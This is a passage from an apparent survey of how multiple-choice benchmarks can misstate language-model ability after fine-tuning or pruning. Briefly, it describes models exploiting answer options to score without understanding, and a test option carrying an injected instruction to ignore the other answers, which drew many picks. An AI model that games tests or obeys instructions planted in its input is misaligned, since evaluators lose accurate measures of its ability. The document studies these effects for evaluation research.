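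Attempts to repair these tests have sometimes made them worse. Models score lower on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, than on the original when simply prompted with the options, but the trained classifier scored higher. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU's four options to ten, mostly by adding wrong answers from GPT-4 Turbo. This lowers the expected accuracy of random guessing from 25% to 10%, yet the classifier's accuracy rose slightly.

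These figures show that the options contain more information than an ordinary model uses. Before its special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has the question may not use the cues at all, although it might learn to, for example by being fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions.

A model may also pick the right option without being given the question because it memorised the options and the correct answer during training. *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that success without the question correlates strongly with contamination, the presence of a benchmark's own questions in the training data. The position of the options and the popularity of the answers had little effect.

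### Leaving the options out

The obvious remedy is to remove the options, but then the model's written answers have to be graded. In answer matching, the model under test gets only the question and writes an answer. A second model gets the question, this answer and a reference answer (the text of the correct option), and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. Matching is easier than grading without a reference answer because it depends mostly on recognising a paraphrase rather than on knowing the subject.

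Chandak and colleagues compared several scoring methods with trusted verdicts on the models' free answers. Their measure of agreement was Scott's π, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a π of 1. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that marks every answer correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its π is −0.18.

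They first tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check:

| Scoring method | Agreement with the checked free answers (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, by the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Judge without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
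| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, required human graders. Two people graded about 800 answers from four large models on each benchmark. They kept the questions that both thought were specific enough and had only one right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The ranking of methods was much the same. The best recent matchers agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Judges without a reference answer did worse, mostly because they accepted wrong answers, and multiple choice did worse still.

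This comparison is a little unfair to multiple choice. The matcher and the judge grade the same text that the human graded, but a multiple-choice score comes from a second attempt at the question, and a model can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. However, this inconsistency should produce disagreements in both directions. In 85% of the disagreements on MATH, the model chose the correct option but its free answer was wrong, so the main reason must be that choosing an answer is easier than writing one.

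Without answer options, accuracy on the remaining GPQA-Diamond questions fell by more than 20 points, and the best model reached only 60%. Some models also changed rank, with several OpenAI chat models moving up. Chandak and colleagues compared unrelated models and did not compare a fine-tuned model with its parent.

Answer matching has practical limits too. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half the questions because they made no sense without their options or had several right answers. The remaining set had a larger share of science and mathematics questions and a smaller share from law, history and psychology. The method can't grade translations or summaries, because they have no single right version. The researchers also didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

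### How far the question moves the prediction

An evaluator can keep the options and try to measure how much the question contributes to the model's choice. In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho, So and Lee (2025) scored every option twice, once with the question and once with an empty string in its place. They attributed the second score to the options and the difference between the two scores to the question. They called a decision choice-sensitive if the options contributed more than the question to the top-scoring option's lead over the runner-up. In tests of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, roughly 20% to 40% of decisions were choice-sensitive under letter and hybrid scoring, and 50% to 60% under cloze scoring.

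Their replacement score is called the normalised probability shift by the question, or NPSQ:

$$\text{NPSQ}(x) = \frac{\log P(x \mid Q, C) - \log P(x \mid C)}{-\log P(x \mid C)}$$

$Q$ is the question, $C$ is whatever the prompt shows of the options, and $x$ is the option being scored. The numerator is the rise in the option's log-probability when the question is added, and the denominator is the largest rise possible. A score of 0 means the question made no difference, 1 means it made the option certain, and a negative score means it made the option less likely.

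In the example about drops of water on a cold glass, "The glass sweats" had a probability of 0.012 under cloze scoring, and the right answer, about condensing vapour, had 0.00024. If their probabilities without the question were 0.006 and 0.000002, the question doubled the first and multiplied the second by 120. Their NPSQ scores would then be 0.14 and 0.36, so the right answer would score higher.

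Cho and colleagues tested NPSQ by replacing one wrong ending in each HellaSwag question with "Hello, everyone." Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the greeting 93% of the time under cloze scoring without length correction, but almost never under NPSQ. That result is nearly guaranteed, because NPSQ subtracts the advantage a phrase gets from being common. In a harder test, they used an option containing an instruction to ignore the others and a claim that its own letter was the best answer. On MMLU, this option received 27% of answers under letter scoring and still received 10% under NPSQ.

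A choice-sensitive answer can still be correct, and the model may still have understood the question. By letter scoring, the same Llama model got 67.8% of MMLU right, and about a fifth of those correct answers were choice-sensitive. The model might have reached some of them from the question anyway. A high NPSQ doesn't prove understanding, because an option that merely repeats words from the question also becomes more likely when the question is included.

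### Reasoning with the options in view

NPSQ works on the probabilities of fixed answers, so it is a poor fit for current models that write out long reasoning first. These models can do much more with a list of options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks with and without options. They defined exploitation as the accuracy that options add beyond guessing. A model that answers a share $A_{FT}$ of questions correctly in free text, and guesses the rest among $k$ options, would score $A_{FT} + (1-A_{FT})/k$. Exploitation is the amount by which its real multiple-choice score, $A_{MC}$, exceeds this:

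$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right)$$

A model with 60% in free text should get 70% with four options. If it gets 90%, $E$ is 20 points.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the gap was even larger for models trained to reason at length. Working out a slightly wrong answer and then picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Raman and colleagues graded free-form answers by fixed rules, which can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

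The timing of the options matters a great deal. Multiple choice remained a good guide to free-text performance when the model had to reason before seeing the options and then give a letter immediately. Many reasoning models can't do this because they start reasoning again as soon as the options appear. Making the wrong options harder was less reliable. Most models gained less from seeing the options in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU, but two Mistral models gained more. Replacing one option with "No other option is correct" worked better. When the question was hidden, this change cut reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.6 points to 5.3.

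The 2026 conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that answer options can also disguise what a model got wrong. For example, the entropy question asks for the total entropy change when a gas expands reversibly, which is zero because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B left out the surroundings and calculated 2.88 J/K. That wasn't among the options, so it chose the nearest, 3.2. Anyone who saw only the letter it chose would suspect an arithmetic mistake, not that it had left out the surroundings.

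### When success without the question is legitimate

A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may still be reasoning about the content of the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the question. All of them did better than chance when shown only the options, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. The researchers then classified the strategies in 180 pieces of written reasoning about ARC. Some were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, noticed what the options had in common, or guessed the missing question and answered that. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if its answer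 was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong.

Guessing a question from its answers takes knowledge and some ingenuity, so a high score without the question doesn't by itself show that a model or a test is flawed. But written reasoning is uncertain evidence of how a model reached its answer. These reasoning traces passed several checks, and the researchers still call them only "soft evidence". The researchers also couldn't rule out that the training data for some models included the questions. None of the guesses repeated a question word for word, but Cao and colleagues' correlation makes memorization a serious alternative explanation.

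Other evidence also suggests that choices-only accuracy overstates the problem. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions, tested ten models and found that questions with shortcuts were not consistently easier for them than other questions. Contaminated questions were easier, and badly written ones were harder.

Some shortcuts are easy to remove once someone has found them. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered an ARC question about exothermic reactions from the options alone. It picked a car engine, the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the engine with a gas stove, the shortcut no longer worked.

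Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber want to repair the multiple-choice format and also use it less. They recommend writing options by the rules that professional examiners follow, and scoring that deducts marks for wrong answers but lets a model abstain. They also recommend contrast sets, which pair two questions that have the same options but different right answers. For example, with the options "the sun" and "rain", one question asks what some aerosols block and the other asks what increases moisture. A model that ignores the question will give the same answer twice and get one wrong, so such pairs are a promising way to check comprehension.

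The paper recommends keeping multiple choice for testing comprehension and the ability to judge answers. For much else, it recommends having models write a short answer without options or justify their choice, because by its estimate at most 7.2% of requests to ChatGPT involve judging or comparing given answers. Votes on free-form answers are harder to reproduce, easy to game and difficult to extend to every subject.

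### Points that could survive a loss

A model that infers the missing question from the options shows real skill, but it could earn the same point after losing the ability to read the question. Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning can therefore understate the loss of comprehension when a model earns points from the options alone, and it hardly matters whether its strategy is shallow or clever.

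Suppose fine-tuning leaves a model unable to understand 10% of a benchmark's questions, all of which it used to answer correctly. If it guesses among four options on those questions, its score falls by 7.5 points. If it instead uses cues as effectively as Chandak and colleagues' classifier did, its score falls by 6.1 points on MMLU and only 1.3 on HellaSwag. This calculation is pessimistic because the classifier was specially trained to use the cues, and an ordinary fine-tuned model isn't.

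None of these studies tested the idea directly. A direct test would take a fine-tuned model that had lost comprehension by some independent measure and compare its options-only accuracy with its parent's. Cho and colleagues came closest to a before-and-after comparison by testing three parent models and their instruction-tuned versions. They found that instruction tuning made answers less choice-sensitive in all but one case. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary instruction tuning, but it is weak evidence about models trained heavily on a narrow task.

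Balepur, Desai and Rudinger fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, either by training it on the right answers or by rewarding reasoning that led to them. Both versions scored above chance when shown the options without the question, but the researchers did not measure whether either had lost any comprehension. A model that loses comprehension can probably still earn points through shortcuts, but these studies do not show how many. It is also unclear whether the Greek-reasoning models' higher scores on HellaSwag came from reading the scenes. Testing the parent and fine-tuned models on the endings alone would show whether they did.

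## Can a model recognise an answer it can no longer give?

Options can also hide a loss in a model that does read the question. The model may no longer be able to produce the right answer unaided but still select it over three wrong alternatives, which is called a recognition-only error. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often damage to a model causes such errors in *The Benchmark Illusion*.

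They damaged their models by pruning, which removes weights so that a model needs less compute to run. Because pruning differs from fine-tuning, their figures don't apply directly to fine-tuned models. But they asked each model the same questions in several formats, before and after pruning, and hardly anyone has done that with fine-tuned models.

### One question in three formats

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and TyDiQA, a set of questions about short passages in many languages. Wen and colleagues took 200 questions in each of nine languages. The prompt always contained the passage, and each question came in three formats:

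- Open generation: the model writes a short answer without seeing any options.
- Generation with candidates shown: the prompt lists the right answer and three wrong ones, and the model writes its answer.
- Multiple-choice scoring: the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four answer texts, and the model writes nothing.

They then removed half of the model's weights with WANDA, which rates each weight by its size and the strength of the signals it receives, and deletes the lowest-rated ones without retraining. Accuracy in open generation fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili. This uneven damage left Wen and colleagues with plenty of failures to examine, though they weren't studying multilingual ability as such.

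The central comparison used only questions that the original model had answered correctly in both open generation and multiple choice. One was "When were the Azores discovered?" The original model wrote "Around 1427", which matched the reference answer. The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which the scoring program marked wrong, but the model still chose "Around 1427" from the options.

After pruning, the model could still recognise the answer but no longer give it for 12% of such questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. It failed in both formats on only a few.

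The formats start from different accuracies, so Wen and colleagues also divided each fall by the accuracy that the format had to lose. Multiple-choice accuracy, for example, fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. If guessing sets a floor of 25%, the model had 65 points to lose and lost 3.2 of them, a normalised drop of 0.05. Their gap measure is the difference between two such drops:

$$\Delta_{PR} = \hat{d}_{FF} - \hat{d}_{MC}$$

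Here $\hat{d}_{FF}$ and $\hat{d}_{MC}$ are the normalised drops in free-form (open) generation and multiple choice. If pruning just made the model worse at everything, the gap between them would be near zero. The average drops were 0.21 for open generation, 0.10 with candidates shown and 0.05 for multiple choice, so the gap was 0.16.

### Why the written answer changes first

In this experiment, the model used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the original model gives "Around" a probability of 0.30 and "the" 0.25 as the first token of its answer about the Azores. After pruning, "the" has 0.28, "in" has 0.20 and "Around" has 0.18, so the model starts with "the" and continues to "the 15th century".

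In the multiple-choice version, the other options might be "Lisbon", "six million" and "Queen Victoria". "Around" has lost two fifths of its probability, but the right option is still easily the most probable, because these three were always much less likely and the answer that overtook it in open generation isn't listed.

The measured ranks fit this account. In the Azores case, the first token of the right answer had dropped to third place. Across all recognition-only errors, the correct first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. On questions that the original model had got wrong, the median was 17.

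If the model still ranks the right answer near the top, sampling several answers should often find it. Wen and colleagues had the model answer 100 questions per language ten times each, sampling each token from the likelier ones in proportion to their probability, and counted a question as recoverable if any of the ten answers was right. Pruning cut greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the recoverable share barely moved, from 57.0% to 56.3%. This is good evidence that the pruned model could still produce the right answers, although a user who gets ten different answers would still have to work out which one is right.

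A single solved example in the prompt also helped. The table shows how far the pruned model fell behind the original in open generation, in percentage points, with and without the example:

| Language | Recognition-only errors | Loss without an example | Loss with one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34% | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Arabic | 35% | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | 39% | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Bengali | 50% | 10.0 | 7.5 |

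Bengali doesn't fit the pattern. It had the highest rate of recognition-only errors, but the example removed only a quarter of its loss. Ten attempts recovered only 12% of the pruned model's failures in Bengali, compared with 59% in Swahili. So a model can pick the right option even when it is far from being able to write it.

### What counts as recognising an answer

In controls run by Wen and colleagues, a list of candidate answers evidently helped because it included the right one, not just because it showed what sort of answer was expected. Accuracy in generation was 46.9% with no candidates, 42.2% with only the three wrong ones, 32.1% with four unrelated ones and 75.8% when the list included the right answer.

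Using wrong options spelled as much like the right one as possible, to make them harder to dismiss, only lowered the recognition-only rate from 27.2% to 26.5%. The pruning method WANDA uses sample text to decide which weights matter, so it might discard weights that other languages need if the sample is all English. A balanced multilingual sample made pruning less harmful in both formats, but the gap between them was still about 44 points.

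Even with these controls, a model could choose correctly by preferring the option whose words it had just read, without working out what the question asked. The wrong options were answers to other questions, so most of them probably didn't appear in the passage, while the right one usually did. Options spelled like the right answer don't remove this cue. Wrong answers taken from the same passage would have been a better control, and without them, calling the result "recognition" overstates what it shows. Because the model was given the passage, the experiment also tests reading more than stored knowledge. This makes it more relevant to comprehension, but less able to show whether the weights still store a fact.

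The scoring of the written answers is also a problem, because the program only checked whether the model's text contained the reference answer. It marked the pruned model's answer about the Azores wrong, though the answer was vague but true, since the year 1427 is in the 15th century. Wen and colleagues got results in the same direction with two other automatic measures, exact match and word overlap, but those would also have penalised this answer. Some recognition-only errors must therefore be changes of wording that a person, or the answer matching that Chandak and colleagues recommend, would have accepted. This may partly explain why one solved example helped so much, since it also shows the model how to phrase an answer.

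The effect appears in more than one model. The recognition-only rate was 38.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini, and Qwen3-8B reached 31.9% on a different dataset, XQuAD. But when Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the gap was clearly positive only for the 8- and 14-billion ones. In the smaller models, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as open generation, so an ordinary multiple-choice benchmark would have detected the damage. Wen and colleagues suggest that large models store information more redundantly, but Phi-3-mini is also small and had a large gap, so size can't fully explain the difference.

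### The thin evidence on fine-tuned models

Pruning only deletes weights, whereas fine-tuning can change how a model tends to word its answers. That could easily produce recognition-only errors, perhaps more than pruning does. Training on multiple-choice questions could also keep a model good at choosing options while its written answers get worse. Checking this requires giving a fine-tuned model and its parent the same questions in both formats and comparing the results question by question, as Wen and colleagues did, but very few such tests exist.

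The closest substitute is an experiment by Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on chemistry questions, software tool use and American bar exam questions, and tested nine abilities the model already had before and after. At the highest learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights), scores on tests with written answers fell by 20 to 49 points on average, depending on the task and training method. Scores on tests with fixed options fell by 3 to 8 points.

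The split was also visible at settings that Joshi and colleagues had chosen to balance new skills against old ones. These are the results for ordinary fine-tuning on the bar exam, averaged over three runs:

| Test | Form of answer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | options | 71.8 | 71.6 | −0.2 |
| HellaSwag | options | 62.0 | 60.9 | −1.1 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | options | 71.0 | 71.2 | +0.2 |
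| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | options | 47.9 | 39.3 | −8.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | written | 73.3 | 50.4 | −22.9 |
| Programming | written | 60.1 | 45.4 | −14.7 |
| MATH | written | 72.3 | 52.9 | −19.4 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | written | 77.2 | 65.2 | −12.0 |
| WildJailbreak (resisting manipulation) | written | 21.5 | 10.7 | −10.9 |

A developer who checked this model with MMLU would have seen almost no decline. But the two kinds of test differ in more than their format. Solving a competition problem takes many correct steps, and one wrong token can ruin a program, so scores on these tests might fall more easily whatever the form of the answer. The scoring program for MATH also looks for the final answer in a box, so a model that left out the box would lose the point even if its mathematics was correct. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this problem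 and suggest multiple-choice versions of the same tasks, to separate knowledge the model has lost from knowledge it still has but fails to produce.

Fine-tuning doesn't always harm written answers more than multiple-choice accuracy. The textbook-trained models in *The Resolution Blind Spot* lost multiple-choice accuracy while their open-ended score rose, but models could earn a higher open-ended score by adopting the style of their training data. The version with the highest open-ended score on 120 questions about weak points had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of all ten models.

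The letter-only check by Kirouane and Petrocheilos comes closest to a same-question test on fine-tuned models. An apparent loss of common sense disappeared under this check, but it was small and covered only one language.

Studies that adapt chatbots to new languages could provide better evidence, because the extra training may damage fluency. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, trained chat models further on plain text in seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil. They expected this to harm the models' ability to converse and follow instructions, and designed a method to restore it. But they measured those abilities in English, because suitable tests in the new languages were scarce, so we can't tell from their results whether a model could still choose an answer in Amharic that it could no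 longer write.

Research on unlearning fine-tunes models to forget something on purpose. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve methods for removing hazardous biological knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They found that multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can miss how much useful ability a model loses along with the hazardous knowledge, especially with methods that push its predictions away from the original model's. Open-ended questions revealed more of that loss. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) helps explain why. Training a model to give wrong answers to open-ended questions may add new associations without removing the old ones, which can still lead it to the right option.

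Other unlearning results are less consistent. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), performance on knowledge that the training was meant to preserve fell most with fill-in-the-blank questions, where the model has to supply the words. But on the claims the training was meant to remove, performance held up better with both fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions than with true-or-false ones. Unlearning is also an unusual form of fine-tuning because it aims to suppress answers, so ordinary training on legal or medical text may have different effects.

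*Beyond Probabilities* had already found in 2024 that multiple-choice results did not reflect free-text performance in models such as LLaMA-2 and Mistral.

### A fact can be available in one format only

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether a model that knows a fact, such as the capital of France, can give it however the question is asked. The study followed 230 simple facts through the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers published versions saved along the way. It presented each fact in six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. A fact counted as available in a format once the model gave the right answer a high enough probability, averaged over ten phrasings and adjusted for guessing.

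Suppose that the model can complete "The capital city of France is", and that it can already handle multiple-choice questions about other facts. If both formats draw on the same stored fact, it should now also pick Paris from a list. In symbols, the point $E(f,t)$ at which fact $f$ becomes available in format $t$ should satisfy

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\, E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

where $E(f,\bar{t})$ is the point at which the fact first becomes available in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ is the point at which the model can handle format $t$ for at least a quarter of the facts. Elhelo and colleagues could test 1,031 combinations of fact and format. In 47.9% of them the fact was not available by the expected point. For a model of 32 billion weights, the figure was 50.3%.

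Facts that first appeared in multiple choice or similar formats were the least likely to carry over to other formats. Excluding transfers to true-or-false statements, these facts were available in another format on time in 3% to 42% of cases, depending on the pair of formats. For facts that first appeared in a format where the model produces the answer, the range was 40% to 90%. Elhelo and colleagues think choosing an answer takes less knowledge of the fact than producing one.

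They also searched trained models for small groups of components that support one fact in one format. In OLMo-2 7B, disabling such a group for a country's official language cut accuracy in the targeted format by 29% to 89%, but changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats by at most 8%. So damage to one format can, in principle, leave another almost unaffected. However, they selected the groups for this property, and nothing suggests that fine-tuning would damage a model so selectively.

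The models depended less on any one group when they wrote out their reasoning. In Gemma-2 9B, disabling the groups for facts about landmarks cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered at once, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Wen and colleagues allowed their models at most 32 tokens per answer, which left almost no room for reasoning. Current models that reason at length might recover many of the answers that theirs failed to write.

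### When multiple choice is a good guide

There is also solid evidence that multiple-choice scores follow written performance closely. To monitor models during pretraining with less compute, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, made multiple-choice versions of four benchmarks that require written answers. They added wrong options, some written by a language model and some borrowed from other questions. For the reading test SQuAD, the wrong options were answers to other questions about the same passage, which removes the cue that Wen and colleagues left in.

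They then tested versions of eight raw pretrained models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, saved at up to ten points during training. The table gives two correlations between the formats, where 1 means perfect agreement. The left-hand column follows each model through its training, and the right-hand one compares the ranking of the models:

| Benchmark | Within a model's training | Ranking of models |
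|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| HumanEvalPack (programming) | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The multiple-choice versions and an even lighter variant together cut evaluation time by a factor of 35 on average. They worked least well for mathematics. The models improved early on the multiple-choice version of GSM8K and then levelled off, so their scores on it did not reflect a sudden later rise in written performance.

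These results are compatible with Wen and colleagues' because a correlation measures whether two scores move together over a whole series, and gives little information about any one step. Both scores climb during pretraining, as a model goes from almost no knowledge to a great deal. For example, a hypothetical model's multiple-choice score might rise through 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 while its written score rises through 5, 20, 35, 50 and 65, which is a perfect correlation. If fine-tuning then takes the multiple-choice score to 69 and the written score to 45, the correlation over all six measurements is still 0.95, despite the 20-point drop in the written score.

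Hangya and colleagues also predicted written scores from multiple-choice ones by fitting a straight line to the three previous measurements. On the invented figures, that line would predict a written score of 63.5 after fine-tuning, when the true score is 45. The method works as long as the relation between the formats stays the same, but fine-tuning or pruning may change it. Hangya and colleagues don't claim that the relation holds in those cases. They tested no fine-tuned chatbots and advise against dropping written tests altogether. In Fraunhofer IIS's *Cheaper AI Evaluation During Training*, a plain-language account of the work, Gold recommends keeping the full tests for occasional spot checks.

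The two kinds of score are related even in fine-tuned models. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the nine abilities they tracked rose and fell together as they varied the training settings, but by very different amounts. They compared two versions of the model trained to use software tools, which did about equally well at the new task (66.3% and 67.4%). The version trained with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 71.6% on MMLU and 69.9% on IFEval, while the other scored 70.5% and 40.1%. The parent scored 71.8% on MMLU, so the more heavily damaged version had lost 1.3 points. That is more than sampling error on a test as long as MMLU, but many developers would accept such a loss without checking whether the model had also got worse at IFEval, where its score fell by 33 points.

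## When the score falls, has the model lost understanding?

A benchmark score can also fall when a model has only changed how it answers. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model ended its reply to the question about drops of water on a cold glass with "Answer: B". Afterwards it might write "Vapour in the air condenses" and omit the letter the scorer expects, which is a format loss. It might write "I would go with B", which a program searching only for "Answer:" would miss. Or, if the fine-tuning data consisted of summaries, it might infer that it should summarise the question. The scorer would mark all three replies wrong, although the model may still understand why cold glasses get wet.

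### What the extraction program misses

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, measured how often automatic scorers misread a reply. They gave a corrected version of MMLU to eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Four people read a sample of 1,000 replies and noted which option, if any, each reply gave as its answer. The table shows how well three automatic methods agreed with these readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 when agreement is perfect. One of the methods, xFinder, is a language model fine-tuned to find the chosen option in a reply.

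| Method | Free reply | Reasoning first | Fixed form required | Solved examples shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Letter scoring | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The phrase search found no answer in 8.2% of replies when the models reasoned first (11.3% in science and mathematics), compared with 0.6% when the prompt required a fixed form. These misses were enough to hide a real gain from reasoning. By phrase search, the models scored 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with the fixed form. When xFinder extracted the answers from the same replies, the scores were 60.3% and 58.0%.

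Molfese and colleagues compared prompts, not fine-tuned models with their original versions. But fine-tuning often changes how long a model reasons and how it words its conclusion, so the phrase search used to extract answers could easily cause an apparent loss of two or three points.

A more lenient answer extractor makes the opposite mistake, finding an answer where the model gave no valid one. The researchers built 1,000 replies in which the reasoning supported one option and the last line named another, and xFinder recognised only 1.9% of them as having no valid answer. It also tended to answer the question itself. It picked a letter for up to 67.6% of deliberately undecided replies to ARC questions, and 82.3% of those letters were right. An extractor that can answer the questions could therefore hide a real loss of understanding by supplying answers that the damaged model failed to give.

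Letter scoring avoids answer extraction, but the model can still drift away from the expected form. In *The Resolution Blind Spot*, the parent put practically all of its probability on the four answer letters, while versions trained repeatedly on textbook prose put only 85% to 91% there. This drift need not have lowered the score, because letter scoring compares only the probabilities of the four letters. The losses also varied widely by subject. The model in use fell by 2.9 points overall but by 10.5 points on computer networks, a net loss of 18 correct answers out of 171 questions. A general change in the form of the answers should have affected all subjects about equally, so at least some of the decline looks like lost knowledge.

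### Losses that follow the formatting

Developers often build a model that can read images by attaching an image encoder to a language model and training the two together. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, took the language part back out of six such models and tested it on text alone. They compared it with a text-only model from the same line, which was not always the immediate parent. The changes are in points:

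| Model | MMLU | BoolQ | IFEval | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | +1.6 | +6.0 | −5.4 | −2.1 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | +3.0 | +7.6 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | −2.1 | −1.2 | −9.6 | −14.3 | −9.8 | −11.2 |
| InternVL3 | +3.0 | +4.5 | −8.9 | −12.5 | −7.1 | −10.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | −2.3 | +0.1 | −7.9 | −11.9 | −8.4 | −8.6 |
| Molmo2-O | 0.0 | −1.5 | −18.7 | −42.7 | −10.6 | −64.6 |

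Scores fell by no more than 2.3 points on MMLU and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Neither test needs a written reply. The other four require the model to write something that a program can parse. EQ-Bench, for example, tests emotional understanding but requires the answer as a block of scores. On IFEval, the language part of Qwen2.5-VL failed 91 prompts that the text-only model passed, and passed 39 that the text-only model failed. Typical failures across the models were an essay cut off before the required 1,200 words and a reply of "My answer" instead of "My answer is maybe". Qwen2.5-VL's most common fault was punctuation, mostly commas in replies that were supposed to have none.

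Choi and colleagues argue that the score drops reflect more than a difference between multiple choice and writing. Three of the models lost 7 to 10 points on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice, and two lost almost nothing on GSM8K, which requires written solutions. This is a good answer to the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't rule out errors by the extraction program. On both tests, the program has to find the final answer in a long piece of reasoning, which is where Molfese and colleagues found the most misses. Choi and colleagues used a lenient extraction setting, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Molmo2-O's collapse on EQ-Bench, with no change on MMLU, looks much more like the result of unreadable score blocks than of a sudden inability to understand feelings.

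Image training did change the models internally. Language models usually direct a large share of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, which seems to keep surplus attention from interfering elsewhere. Image training disrupted this pattern most in the models with the largest IFEval losses. Across six models, the pattern's strength before image training predicted the order of their later losses almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97), and the correlation was still 0.88 in a panel of 17. Mixing the text-only model's weights back in did not restore the lost ability in any of seven settings. Losing the ability to follow format instructions can therefore be hard to reverse, and it matters to anyone who needs a reply without commas, even if the model understands what it reads as well as before.

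### Answering a different question

A language model has to infer from the prompt which task it is performing. In 2024, Kotha and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data, so that the model applies its new skill to prompts that call for an old one. The nutrition models did something similar when they answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate count. If the proposal is right, the old ability should return when the prompt looks unlike the fine-tuning data. Since that data is mostly in English, Kotha and colleagues translated their prompts into other languages, and fine-tuned models often behaved like the original models again. The researchers called this method conjugate prompting, and *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (2026) still lists it among the ways to recover lost abilities.

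A similar pattern appears in models that process images. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) describes models that learned to identify birds, then count objects, then answer questions about pathology images. After the counting stage, their captions for ordinary pictures showed a strong bias from the counting task, though one model could still name the boots in a photograph. After the pathology stage, the captions were normal again.

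More recent work has measured how long an unused ability lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped writing with the missing rules. But they could still read a text that used those rules and predict how it should continue, and this ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before it too decayed. With $\eta$ as the learning rate, the two times scaled as

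$$t_{\text{writing}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{reading}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

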